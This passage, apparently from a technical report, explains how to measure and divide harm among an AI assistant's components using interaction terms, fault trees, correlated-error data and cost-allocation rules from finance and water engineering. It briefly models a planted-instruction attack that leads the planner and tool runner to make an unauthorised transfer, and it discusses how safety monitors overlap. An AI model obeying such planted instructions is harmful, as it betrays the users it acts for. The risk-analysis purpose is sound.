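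Subtracting the totals makes the errors larger. Suppose the owners have measured each of the assistant's totals independently with a relative standard error of 10%, so the total of 100 has a standard error of 10 points, the total of 60 has one of 6, and so on. The three-way term combines the errors of all the totals. It comes out as 18 with a standard error of 13, so the owners couldn't distinguish it from zero. They would need about 50 times as many runs to measure it to within 10%.

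Liu's results show the same problem. The largest three-way interaction Liu reports among the agent's parts was 0.175, on a scale where the best configuration scored 0.284. The 95% confidence interval for that interaction ran from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu treats the result as a lead to follow up rather than a finding.

### Cheaper methods and what they assume

**Ignoring large groups.** With ten components, the owners could test only each component alone and each pair, which takes 56 configurations instead of 1,024, including the one with every component replaced. This assumes that groups of three or more add nothing. For the assistant, the predicted total would be 82 points, missing the 18 from the three-way term. The owners can detect such a gap by running the complete system once at today's fault levels, because the measured total minus the predicted total equals the sum of the omitted terms.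 They still won't know which groups are responsible, and positive and negative terms may cancel out.

Beaumaster and Schrater studied rules for deciding whether agents should act on their guesses, where acting helps if every guess is right and harms if every guess is wrong. They proved that a rule that accounts only for single errors and pairs of errors is correct for every possible system only if all interactions among three or more errors are zero. Otherwise, a helpful system and a harmful one can match on single errors and pairs, so the rule gives the same answer for both.

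In tests, measuring pairwise interactions was usually enough. A rule that used only the harm from single errors approved an average of 8.6 clearly harmful deployments out of 57 cases. Adding pairwise interactions reduced this to 1.5, and adding data on how often the errors coincided reduced it to zero. The method did badly when agents made about eight related errors at once, where it rejected a useful deployment.

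Liu's experiment is weak evidence for ignoring interactions altogether. A model with one fixed effect for each part explained 92% of the variation in the agent's scores and predicted unseen combinations better than a model with pairwise terms. But the pairwise model had 16 parameters to fit to 32 noisy scores, so its predictions were bound to be poor. The scores also measured success at answering questions, not harm to users. Interactions are a greater concern for harm, since an incident may require several safeguards to fail together.

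Sampling random orders, as Tang and colleagues did, makes large systems manageable, but the results are reliable only if the sample includes the combinations that matter. Sampling doesn't help much when there are few components. For ten components, 1,000 orders require 10,000 evaluations, while there are only 1,024 configurations to run. Sampling also doesn't make rare harms easier to detect, since most of the sampled orders would contain no harm.

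The owners can give every configuration the same tasks, documents and attacks, so chance differences between the inputs cancel out. Suppose each point of harm is one incident, and replacing retrieval with its reference version cuts the incidents from 100 to 42. If the two runs use different tasks, the difference of 58 has a standard error of about 12. If they use the same tasks, and the replacement prevents 58 incidents without causing new ones, the standard error is about 8. With separate tasks, the owners would need about 2.4 times as many runs to get the same precision.

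The saving depends on the configurations behaving alike on tasks that the replacement doesn't affect. Language models choose their words partly at random, so testers often fix the *random seed*, the number that determines those choices. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a model's errors on different questions were linked when all the questions shared one seed, but found no link when the answers were drawn independently. Testers should therefore give each task its own seed and reuse that seed when they run the task in different configurations.

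Engineers often break a harm into steps with a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Suppose one task in 1,000 brings in a planted instruction, the planner obeys one in ten of these, and the tool runner carries out one in ten of the resulting orders without asking. Multiplying these rates gives one unauthorised transfer in 100,000 tasks. If the owners put a planted instruction into every test, the rate rises to 1 in 100, and they can estimate it to a 10% relative standard error with about 10,000 runs instead of 10 million. To convert that into a rate for normal use, they still need to know how many tasks contain a planted instruction, and the estimate of one in 1,000 has to come from operating data.

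Testing the planner and the tool runner separately would take even less work, but it assumes their failures are independent. If the tool runner shares the planner's weaknesses and fails to ask in half the cases where the planner was fooled, the true rate is five times the estimate. A fault tree also leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, apply a similar idea to AI agents. They describe a failure as a path through layers such as sensors, data, computation and action. They then calculate the chance that the path ends in catastrophe using a *Markov chain*, a model in which a system jumps between states at set rates. For a warehouse robot, they put this chance at 51% within the 0.75-second window they studied, and calculated that it would be about 1.5 times as high without the controls.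 Their 5,000 simulated trajectories came from the model itself, so they show how uncertain its inputs are, not whether it matches a real robot. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that experts chose the values, that the model treats several factors as independent, and that overlapping controls need to be modelled together. This makes the method more useful for comparing repairs than for deciding whether a system is under 60 points.

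**Asking experts.** Where no test is possible, the owners can ask experts to estimate how much harm a group of faults would cause. Averaging their estimates helps only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater found that in a large forecasting tournament, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent. Sharing the same training made no difference to how often pairs were wrong together. Pairs who worked in the same team and saw each other's forecasts were wrong together 15% more often than pairs from different teams, although the forecasters may not have joined teams at random. It is therefore sensible to collect estimates before the experts discuss them.

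A panel of AI models would be a weak replacement for such experts. Given the correlations that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports, the average of three models' forecasts is about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts of the same quality.

### Correlated errors between language models

Several of these methods are safe only if components fail independently, so it matters how strongly language models' errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept the same false claim as

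*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the models both err 0.5% of the time if they are independent. If the better model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. A correlation of 0.25 gives 2.1%.

A common remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 openly available models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether it accepted a claim. With one type of classifier, mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen when the less correlated model makes more errors of its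 own.

Stronger models don't stop copies from failing together. Beaumaster and Schrater had three copies of a model read the opening of a card game and infer which signalling convention a teammate was using. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong 16% and 9% of the time, whereas independent errors would have made these rates 3.4% and 0.15%. The three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers, and letting the model reason for longer didn't raise that number. A team of different Claude models did somewhat better, with a joint failure rate of 7.5%.

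Majority votes lose accuracy for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

Measuring every pair of components doesn't reveal how often a larger group fails together. If three components each fail half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, all three may fail together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted 2.3%. The count is small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%,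 is above the prediction.

Components can also share causes of failure that lie outside the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points to corrupted search indexes, monitoring data and tools that several agents rely on. A checking component is especially exposed to shared causes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models their effect by multiplying the checker's detection rate by the probability that it doesn't share the cause of the failure. A checker that normally catches 90% of errors would catch 63% if it shared the cause in three cases out of ten.

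Correlation between errors can increase or reduce harm. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two guesses that are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm requires both to be wrong, it occurs 4% of the time when the errors are independent and 20% when they always coincide. If one wrong guess is enough, harm occurs 36% of the time when the errors are independent but only 20% when they always coincide, because two mistakes on the same occasion do no more damage than one. The assistant's positive interaction terms represent harm that requires both faults, so its owners should expect shared errors to increase it.

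The replacement experiment doesn't assume that components fail independently. If retrieval and the planner tend to fail on the same tasks, the runs with both at today's fault level include that tendency, so the 30 points already reflect it. The owners can go wrong if they assume independence when they use the result to predict the effect of a change. For example, the earlier figure of 43 points for a new base model that halves both fault levels assumes that only a quarter of the joint faults remain. If the new model fixes the same half of the tasks for both components, half of the joint faults remain, and the total falls only to 55. After changing anything that components share, the owners should rerun the joint configurations instead of relying on the old terms.

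## Charging each component for the difference it makes

Once the owners have measured the totals, the simplest way to charge a component is by the amount of harm that would disappear if it had no faults. The table gives this amount, called the with-and-without contribution, for each of the assistant's components.

| Component replaced | Harm today | Harm after replacement | With-and-without contribution |
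|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (A) | 100 | 42 | 58 |
| Planner (B) | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Tool runner (C) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Sum | | | 178 |

To obtain these figures, the owners need one run of the whole system and one more for each component. Ten components therefore require 11 configurations instead of 1,024.

The contributions sum to 178 points instead of 100 because replacing any one member of a group removes the group's whole interaction term. The stand-alone harms total 40 points and are counted once. The pair terms total 42 and are counted twice, and the three-way term of 18 is counted three times, so the sum is 40 + 84 + 54 = 178. At $1,000 a point, the owners would collect $178,000 from the teams for $100,000 of harm.

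### Incremental cost and risk capital

Accountants use the same calculation to find a participant's *incremental cost*, which is the cost of a whole project minus its cost without that participant. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) describes a fairness test that nobody should pay less than their incremental cost, because the other participants would then be subsidising them. No division of the assistant's harm can pass this test, because the three teams would have to be assigned at least 58, 80 and 40 points, and there are only 100 points to divide.

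Merton and Perold (1993), in *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms*, applied with-and-without comparisons to *risk capital*, which is roughly what it would cost a firm to insure itself fully against losses on its net assets. A business's contribution is the firm's risk capital minus the amount the firm would need without that business. In finance, the contributions usually sum to less than the total. For the two independent losses with standard deviations of 3 and 4, the combined standard deviation is 5. Without the smaller loss it would be 4, and without the larger it would be 3, so the contributions are 1 and 2. They sum to 3, leaving 2 of the 5 units unallocated because dropping either loss alone would not remove them.

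*Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies* (Myers and Read, 2001) gives the example of an insurer with three lines of business that holds $150 of capital as protection against default. Closing one line would reduce the capital the insurer needs by $35, $46 or $58, depending on the line. These reductions sum to $139, so charging each line for its own reduction would leave $11 of the capital unallocated.

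Merton and Perold concluded that a firm generally can't allocate all its risk capital to its businesses, and that trying to do so "can significantly distort the true profitability of individual businesses". Myers and Read accept this for large decisions, such as leaving a line of business or acquiring a big block of new policies. But for a firm's existing lines, they would allocate all the capital according to the effect of small changes in each line. Guo, Bauer and Zanjani (2021), in *Capital Allocation Techniques*, describe the common view that allocations can guide small changes to a portfolio but not decisions to enter or leave a business.

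Many companies want figures that add up to the total anyway. In a survey of 123 large, diversified firms, cited in a chapter by Biddle and Steinberg in Young's book, more than 80% allocated the common costs of management and service departments to their divisions. Most said they did so to remind managers that these costs exist and that divisional profits have to cover them.

### Two monitors that back each other up

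With-and-without figures can make good safeguards look much less useful than they are. Suppose two independent monitors each miss 10% of the harm, so together they cut it from 100 points to 1. Removing either monitor would raise the harm only to 10, so each gets a credit of 9. The credits total 18, but the monitors together remove 99 points. The missing 81 points are the harm that both monitors catch, and neither gets credit for it because the other would have caught it anyway.

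A monitor's credit also depends on how many other monitors there are. Its credit is 90 points when it works alone, 9 with one backup and 0.9 with two, although it catches the same fraction of the harm in every case. If two monitors always missed the same harm, 10 points would get through whether one or both were running, so each monitor's credit would be zero.

These credits use "no monitor" as the reference version. Using a perfect monitor instead produces the opposite error. One point of harm gets through today, and a perfect replacement for either monitor would stop it, so each monitor's contribution is 1 and the two sum to 2. The owners therefore need to decide whether to divide the credit for the 99 points removed or the charge for the 1 point that remains.

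### Where the unscaled figure is right

Owners deciding whether to replace one component and leave the rest alone need its with-and-without contribution. Suppose each point of harm costs $1,000 and replacing the tool runner costs $30,000 a month. The replacement prevents 40 points of harm, which saves $40,000, so the owners should make it. If they had first scaled the three contributions down to sum to 100, the tool runner's figure would be 22.5, and they would wrongly reject the change because they would expect it to save only $22,500.

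The same reasoning applies to adding a component. Perold (2005), in *Capital Allocation in Financial Firms*, recommends that a financial firm valuing a new project subtract a capital cost that reflects the risk the project adds to the whole firm. Biddle and Steinberg quote a similar warning from the economist George Stigler, who considered it irrational to let an allocation of common costs affect how much of a product a firm makes. He thought the firm should make the product if its price at least covers its minimum marginal cost.

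The unscaled figure also works for partial repairs to the assistant, as long as only one component changes. Harm changes in proportion to each fault level, so halving the tool runner's faults reduces harm by 20 points. For the same reason, the contributions equal the figures that Euler allocation gives for this system.

These contributions don't predict the effect of changing several components at once. The contributions of retrieval and the tool runner sum to 98 points, but replacing both would lower the total by only 80, because both contributions include the same three-way term of 18. Before changing a group of components, the owners should measure the total with the whole group changed.

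### Scaling the contributions down

The easiest way to make the contributions add up to the total is to multiply them all by the same number. For the assistant, that number is 100/178, which makes the shares 32.6 for retrieval, 44.9 for the planner and 22.5 for the tool runner. The two financial losses would get 1.67 and 3.33 of the 5 units, and each monitor would get credit for 49.5 of the 99 points.

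Myers and Read call allocations based on removal figures "at best arbitrary, and probably perverse". One problem is that scaling reduces every contribution by the same percentage, even those with no double counting. Suppose the assistant also has a logging service that leaks 10 points' worth of private data a month and doesn't interact with anything. The total rises to 110, and the contributions now sum to 188. The logging team's share is 10 × 110/188 = 5.9 points, although it is solely responsible for 10. The other three teams' combined share rises from 100 to 104.1, so they are charged for about 4 points of harm that the logging service caused.

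### Charging in order of arrival

Another fix is to add the components one at a time and charge each for the increase in risk it causes. The charges always add up to the total risk, because the risk starts at zero and every increase is charged to a component. But the charges depend heavily on the order in which the components are added.

| Order of arrival | Retrieval | Planner | Tool runner | Sum |
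|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, planner, tool runner | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Tool runner, planner, retrieval | 58 | 32 | 10 | 100 |

Both rows describe the same assistant with the same faults. Retrieval is charged 10 points if the company built it first and 58 if it came last, because a late component's charge includes its interactions with everything already there. The monitor installed first is credited with 90 points, and an identical one installed later is credited with 9.

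*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) shows the same effect with three towns that build a joint water supply. The middle town would pay $2.6 million, $3.8 million or $4.2 million, depending on when it joins. Each town joins only once, but AI teams replace their components often, and it isn't obvious whether a rewritten planner keeps its old place in the order. If it moves from second place to last, its charge rises from 50 points to 80, even if the new version is exactly as faulty as the old one.

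Order of arrival does suit a decision about whether to add the next component. If the company already has retrieval and the planner, today's tool runner will add 40 points of harm, and the owners should weigh that against the tool runner's benefits. For dividing the total, Seog and Shin (2009), in *Comparison between Financial Theory and Cooperative Game Theory in Risk Capital Allocation*, prefer the Shapley value, which averages each component's contribution over all possible orders. They argue that it handles the order of arrival properly and also allocates the capital that Merton and Perold's approach leaves out.

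### The separable-costs method

American water engineers have used a more careful fix for decades. A dam can control floods, make a river navigable and generate electricity. One dam for all three purposes costs less than three separate projects, but somebody has to divide that cost among the purposes. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a 1933 act directed the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal agency developing the Tennessee River, to divide the cost of its early projects among flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and power.

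Young recounts that the TVA claimed to rely on judgement rather than any one formula. The economist J. S. Ransmeier, who studied the agency's work in 1942, compared this to a "trance method" of valuation, but he found that the TVA used a formula and then rounded the results. The formula was a variant of a proposal by Martin Glaeser, an economics professor at the University of Wisconsin. Engineers refined it into the *separable costs–remaining benefits method*.

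A federal committee recommended the refined method in 1950 in the Green Book, a guide that agencies didn't have to follow, as Resources' *New Guidelines for Water* notes. In 1954 the Army, the Interior Department and the Federal Power Commission agreed to accept it along with two alternatives. In *EP 1165-2-1* (1999), the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers still considered it the best choice for general use.

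The method has four steps:

1. For each purpose, find its *separable cost*, which is the cost of the whole project minus the cost of the project without that purpose. This is a with-and-without contribution.
2. Find the most that the purpose could justify paying. This is the value of its benefits or the cost of the cheapest separate project that would provide them, whichever is lower.
3. Subtract the separable cost from that maximum to get the *remaining benefit*.
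4. Charge each purpose its separable cost, and divide the rest of the project's cost in proportion to the remaining benefits.

The table shows these steps applied to TVA cost data (in millions of dollars) that Young reproduces. The calculation relies on the assumption that each purpose's benefits are worth at least as much as a separate project would cost.

| Purpose | Cost of a separate project | Separable cost | Remaining benefit | Share of the joint cost | Total charge |
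|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 | 45.2 | 118.3 | 72.3 | 117.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 | 33.8 | 107.1 | 65.4 | 99.2 |
| Power | 250.1 | 111.0 | 139.1 | 85.0 | 196.0 |
| All three (rounded) | 554.4 | 190.0 | 364.5 | 222.6 | 412.6 |

The joint project costs $141.9 million less than three separate ones, and every purpose gets part of the saving. Navigation, for example, pays $46 million less than it would for its own project. The Corps of Engineers justifies the method on the grounds that each purpose pays at least the cost of including it and at most what it would pay elsewhere, and that all share in the advantages of building together.

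Combining the assistant's components produces no savings to share. The separable costs are the components' contributions: 58 for retrieval, 80 for the planner and 40 for the tool runner. The costs of "separate projects" are their stand-alone harms of 10, 20 and 10. Retrieval's minimum charge of 58 is therefore higher than its maximum of 10. Subtracting each separable cost from the stand-alone harm gives remaining benefits of −48, −60 and −30. The joint cost is also negative, at 100 − 178 = −78. Young points out that the formula assumes no remaining benefit is negative, which is always true when combining participants never costs more than serving them separately.

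The arithmetic still works, because the negative signs cancel. Retrieval's charge is 58 − 78 × 48/138 = 30.9 points, the planner's is 46.1 and the tool runner's is 23.0. A simpler method gives the same figures and suggests a better justification for them. It charges each team for its stand-alone harm, then divides the 60 points of interaction harm among the teams in proportion to how much of it their components take part in.

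| | Retrieval | Planner | Tool runner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone harm | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Interaction harm the component takes part in | 48 | 60 | 30 | 138 |
| Share of the 60 points of interaction harm | 20.9 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 60 |
| Total charge | 30.9 | 46.1 | 23.0 | 100 |

The results are within 1.7 points of those from proportional scaling, but this method handles the logging service better. The logging service doesn't interact with the other components, so its team's charge is exactly 10 points and the other charges don't change. For ten components, the owners must measure 21 configurations: the full system, each component alone, and the system without each component.

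These measurements leave out most groups, which can make the charges unfair. Young and colleagues applied the method to a water project for 18 Swedish municipalities, combined into six groups. The method charged three neighbouring groups 29.8 million kronor in total, although they could have supplied themselves for 27.3 million. Young and colleagues concluded that, judged by principles of fairness, the method "may be one of the worst" they compared.

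They also objected that someone's charge can fall when the project becomes more expensive. In a version of the TVA example where the total cost is $515 million, Young adds an overrun of $3 million and finds that the charge for power drops by $169,000. The overrun raises each of the three separable costs by $3 million, so the joint cost left to divide shrinks by $6 million. Most of that joint cost had been charged to power. The assistant's charges, by contrast, all rise if its three-way term grows by 10 points, to 34.2, 49.2 and 26.7.

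The method is least reliable when some faults compound and others overlap. Suppose three components, X, Y and Z, each cause 20 points of harm alone. X and Y together cause 28, X and Z cause 32, Y and Z cause 31, and all three cause 51. Their with-and-without contributions are 20, 19 and 23, so replacing Z would help most. But the method charges X 20 points, Y 24.5 and Z only 6.5. The remaining benefits are 0, 1 and −3, and dividing by their sum of −2 turns small differences between the components into large ones. Before using the method, the owners should compare each component's contribution with its stand-alone harm. They need a different rule if the contribution is higher than the stand-alone harm for some components and lower for others.

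## Euler allocation, which charges by rate of change

A with-and-without contribution measures what would happen if a component lost all its faults, but most releases change a component much less than that. *Euler allocation* starts from small changes. It multiplies each component's level by the rate at which total risk rises with that level. *The Marginal Cost of Risk, Risk Measures, and Capital Allocation* (Bauer and Zanjani, 2011) reports that financial firms widely use versions of this rule to set prices and judge performance.

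### Why the shares add up

Let R be the total risk and *u*₁ to *u*ₙ the levels of the components. Suppose that doubling every level doubles the risk, and that the same holds for any other factor *t*:

R(*tu*₁, …, *tu*ₙ) = *t*R(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)

As *t* increases, both sides must grow at the same rate. The right side grows at the rate R. On the left, the level *tu*₁ grows at the rate *u*₁, and this raises the risk by *u*₁ times the rate at which risk rises with that level. The same is true of every other component. At *t* = 1 this gives

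*u*₁ ∂R/∂*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ ∂R/∂*u*ₙ = R

where ∂R/∂*u*₁ is the rate at which R rises with *u*₁ while the other levels stay fixed. Each term on the left is one component's Euler share, so the shares sum to the total without any scaling.

For the two independent losses with standard deviations of 3 and 4, R = √(9*u*₁² + 16*u*₂²), which is 5 when both levels are 1. The Euler shares are the rates of change at that point, 9/5 = 1.8 and 16/5 = 3.2. They add up to the full 5 units, while the with-and-without contributions of 1 and 2 left 2 units unallocated.

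Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, gives the general formula for dividing up a standard deviation. Each loss's share is its covariance with the total (a measure of how far the two move together) divided by the total's standard deviation. A loss that tends to come in bad months therefore has a larger share than an equally variable loss that doesn't, and one that offsets the others can have a negative share.

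The rule also works for *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases. Suppose there are ten equally likely months, and two components have the following losses in the two months with the largest combined losses.

| | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two worst months | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The other | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The expected shortfall for the worst fifth of months is 10, and the two components' shares are 6 and 4. If all of the first component's losses rise by 1%, the same two months remain the worst, and their average total rises by 0.06 to 10.06. That increase is 1% of 6, which matches the first component's share.

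To use these shares to divide a limit on losses in the worst 5% of months, the assistant's owners would first have to divide each month's loss among the components. The table assumes that someone has already done so, but there is no obvious way to divide the loss from a fraud that needs faults in all three components.

### Guidance for small changes

Tasche's main argument for Euler allocation is that it shows which businesses to enlarge. Here, a portfolio's return is its expected profit divided by its risk, and a business's return is its expected profit divided by its share of that risk. The shares guide decisions correctly if slightly enlarging any business with an above-average return raises the portfolio's return. Tasche proved that if the risk measure changes smoothly, only Euler allocation gives shares with this property for every possible set of expected profits. These shares add up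 to the total risk only if multiplying the size of every business by the same factor also multiplies the risk by that factor.

Suppose the business behind the smaller loss expects a profit of 0.8 and the other expects 1.2. The portfolio's return per unit of risk is 2/5 = 0.40. If the owners split the 5 units of risk in proportion to the stand-alone risks of 3 and 4, the first business gets 2.14 units and a return of 0.37, so they would shrink it. With its Euler share of 1.8, its return is 0.44, so they would expand it. Expanding is right, because making the business 10% larger raises the portfolio's return from 0.400 to 0.401. But doubling its size lowers the return to 0.388. Euler shares only guide small changes, and the owners have to recalculate them after each one.

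In an AI product, the counterpart of a component's profit is the engineering cost that the company saves by tolerating a higher fault level in that component. The company should first reduce faults in the components where tolerating them saves the least per point of harm.

### The choice of risk measure

Euler shares also depend on how the owners measure risk. Holden (2024), in *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation*, considers two independent investments. The first has a 0.75% chance of losing 200, and the second has a 0.75% chance of losing 100. The table gives the Euler shares under four risk measures. *Value-at-risk* is the smallest amount for which the chance of a larger loss is at most 1%.

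| Risk measure | Total | First investment's share | Second investment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 19.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | 175.6 | 150 | 25.6 |
| Value-at-risk | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Under value-at-risk, the first investment has no share although it can lose twice as much as the second. A loss of 200 or more happens in only 0.75% of cases, which is below the 1% cutoff, so it doesn't affect the measure. The second investment's manager could benefit from increasing its possible loss. If that loss rose from 100 to 201, the second investment's share would fall to zero and the first's would rise to 200. Holden points out that a manager could increase the loss by promising to give money to charity whenever the investment makes a loss.

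The assistant's owners should calculate shares from the same measure that they use for the limit. Holden tested a mix, with value-at-risk for the total and expected shortfall for the shares, on a portfolio of two other assets. When the portfolio was balanced so that both assets had about the same return on their shares, its overall return was far from the best available.

Bauer and Zanjani object more broadly that economic theory rarely determines which risk measure a firm should use, so rates taken from an arbitrary measure give arbitrary prices. They instead start with an insurer that maximises its profit and whose customers lose part of their claims if it fails. From this they calculate what each customer's risk costs the insurer, then find the measure whose Euler rates equal those costs.

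The resulting risk measure lacks properties that theorists usually require, including that combining risks never increases the total. Expected shortfall generally gives the wrong costs. It puts too little weight on the worst outcomes if customers are strongly averse to risk or could lose much of their wealth, and too much if they are nearly indifferent to risk or could lose only a little. But if deposit insurance fully protects customers, the regulator's measure gives the right costs.

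The harm function F has the same limitation, because it counts one 6,000-point fraud the same as 6,000 one-point incidents. If the fraud would ruin a customer and the small incidents would not, the owners should account for this when they assign points, before calculating any rates.

### Denault's fairness conditions

Denault approached the problem by asking what a fair division would look like. Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, restate the three conditions formally:

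- **No overcharging:** no group of parts pays more than its stand-alone risk.
- **Equal treatment:** two parts pay the same if they add equal amounts of risk to every group of the other parts.
- **Credit for cash:** a riskless sum of money receives a credit equal to its value.

In *Risk capital allocation and cooperative pricing of insurance liabilities*, Tsanakas and Barnett (2003) explain the no-overcharging condition using insurers that pool their risks. A group of insurers has a reason to leave the pool if it would need less capital on its own than the pool charges it.

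The Euler shares of the two independent losses, 1.8 and 3.2, are below their stand-alone risks of 3 and 4. In the expected-shortfall example, the first component averages a loss of 6 in the two months that are worst for the whole system. Its own two worst months must average at least 6, so its share can't exceed its stand-alone risk. By the same reasoning, the combined share of any group of components can't exceed the group's stand-alone risk.

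Buch and Dorfleitner showed that these results depend on two properties of the risk measure. Euler shares add up to the total risk if risk scales in proportion to the size of the portfolio, and they satisfy the no-overcharging condition if combining parts never produces more risk than the sum of their separate risks. They also proved the converse, that the shares have these features for every portfolio only if the measure has the matching properties.

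The equal-treatment condition causes more trouble. Suppose a bank measures risk as the standard deviation minus any cash. One position has a standard deviation of 3 and comes with 2 in cash, so its risk is 1. A hedge, which always moves in the opposite direction, has a standard deviation of 1 and no cash, so its risk is also 1. Together they have a standard deviation of 2 and 2 in cash, so their total risk is 0. Equal treatment would require a share of 0 for each. The Euler shares are 1 for the position and −1 for the hedge, because a slightly larger hedge would reduce the total. The Euler shares are more useful here, since equal shares would not show that the bank should buy more of the hedge. Buch and Dorfleitner proved that Euler shares are guaranteed to satisfy equal treatment only if total risk always equals the sum of the separate risks, in which case there is no diversification benefit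 to divide.

### What goes wrong when faults compound

Raising all three of the assistant's fault levels by 1% raises its harm by about 1.78%, so the harm is not proportional to the fault levels. Each component's Euler figure is the sum of the coefficients of all the terms that contain that component's level.

| Component | Calculation | Euler figure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (A) | 10 + 30 + 0 + 18 | 58 |
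| Planner (B) | 20 + 30 + 12 + 18 | 80 |
| Tool runner (C) | 10 + 0 + 12 + 18 | 40 |
| Sum | | 178 |

These are also the with-and-without contributions. The two rules agree whenever a component's level enters every term to the first power at most. In that case, we can write the harm as

F = G + *u*H

where *u* is the component's level and neither G nor H depends on it. Harm rises with *u* at the rate H, so the Euler figure is *u*H. Setting *u* to zero leaves G, so the with-and-without contribution is F − G, which is also *u*H. For retrieval, G is 42 and H is 58.

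The rules differ when the harm formula raises a level to a power above one. Suppose an attack succeeds only when two planted passages both get past the retrieval service, so harm is 10*a*². At *a* = 1, replacing the service would remove 10 points, but the Euler figure is 20 because harm rises at the rate 20*a*. The Euler figure can therefore be twice the total harm even in a system with a single component.

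No rule can satisfy the no-overcharging condition for the assistant. The condition would limit the components' shares to their stand-alone harms of 10, 20 and 10, which sum to 40, but the shares have to sum to 100. The reverse condition is more suitable for compounding faults, and requires every group's share to be at least the harm it would cause alone. Otherwise, other teams would be assigned harm that their components had no part in.

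### The straight-path allocation

The Euler figures for the assistant are too high because they use only the rates at today's fault levels, where the interactions are strongest. The *straight-path allocation* instead averages the rates while all the levels rise together from 0 to today's values. Researchers usually call it the Aumann–Shapley rule. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (2025) gives the formula, which for component *i* with today's level at 1 is

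share of *i* = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂*u*ᵢ(*t*, …, *t*) d*t*

For retrieval, the rate when all levels equal *t* is 10 + 30*t* + 18*t*². Its average as *t* goes from 0 to 1 is 10 + 15 + 6 = 31.

| Level of all three components | Retrieval's rate | Planner's rate | Tool runner's rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 29.5 | 45.5 | 20.5 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 58 | 80 | 40 | 178 |
| Average over the whole path | 31 | 47 | 22 | 100 |

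The averages add up because, at each point on the path, the three rates sum to the rate at which total harm is rising. Together they account for the entire rise from 0 to 100. For the assistant, the result is the same as splitting each interaction term equally among its members: 15 points each for the AB term, 6 each for the BC term and 6 each for the ABC term. (The Shapley value gives the same shares for this system.)

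If risk rises in proportion to the levels, the rates stay the same all along the path, so the straight-path and Euler shares are equal. Denault's main result, that the Aumann–Shapley rule is fair and practical for financial risk, concerns that case. Sui and Tang show more generally that if doubling every level multiplies the risk by 2 to the power *r*, each straight-path share is the Euler figure divided by *r*. If a system's harm came only from pairs of faults, *r* would be 2 and its Euler figures would be twice its straight-path shares. The assistant has a mixture of single, paired and three-way terms, so no single divisor works.

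The straight-path rule therefore avoids a fault of proportional scaling. The separate logging service gets exactly its own 10 points, and the other teams' shares don't change. The rule also satisfies the reverse fairness condition, since retrieval and the planner together get 78 points, more than the 60 they would cause without a faulty tool runner.

According to Tsanakas and Barnett, several groups of economists, including Billera and Heath (1982) and Mirman and Tauman (1982), found that this is the only rule that meets certain reasonable requirements for prices that cover a shared cost. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2016), in *Capital allocation for portfolios with non-linear risk aggregation*, note that these derivations assume costs can be split into parts and allocated separately, an assumption that is hard to interpret for risk capital.

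The rule also depends on the path. In Sui and Tang's example, risk is the product of two levels. Raising both levels together from 0 to 1 charges each component half the risk, but raising one after the other charges all of it to the component that rises second. For the assistant, raising the levels one at a time would reproduce the charges by order of arrival, such as 10, 50 and 40. The straight path raises all the levels together and so favours no component. It is a convention, because nobody expects the three teams to improve their components at the same rate.

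The shares also depend on how the owners define the fault level. The straight-path rule splits the 30-point interaction between retrieval and the planner into 15 and 15. Suppose the planner's team uses a different scale, on which today's version is still 1 and the reference version is still 0, but harm rises with the square of the level. The interaction becomes 30*as*², where *s* is the planner's level on the new scale, and the shares of this interaction become 10 for retrieval and 20 for the planner, even though the system hasn't changed. The owners can prevent this by defining levels between 0 and 1 as the proportion of tasks that use today's version, as in the replacement experiment.

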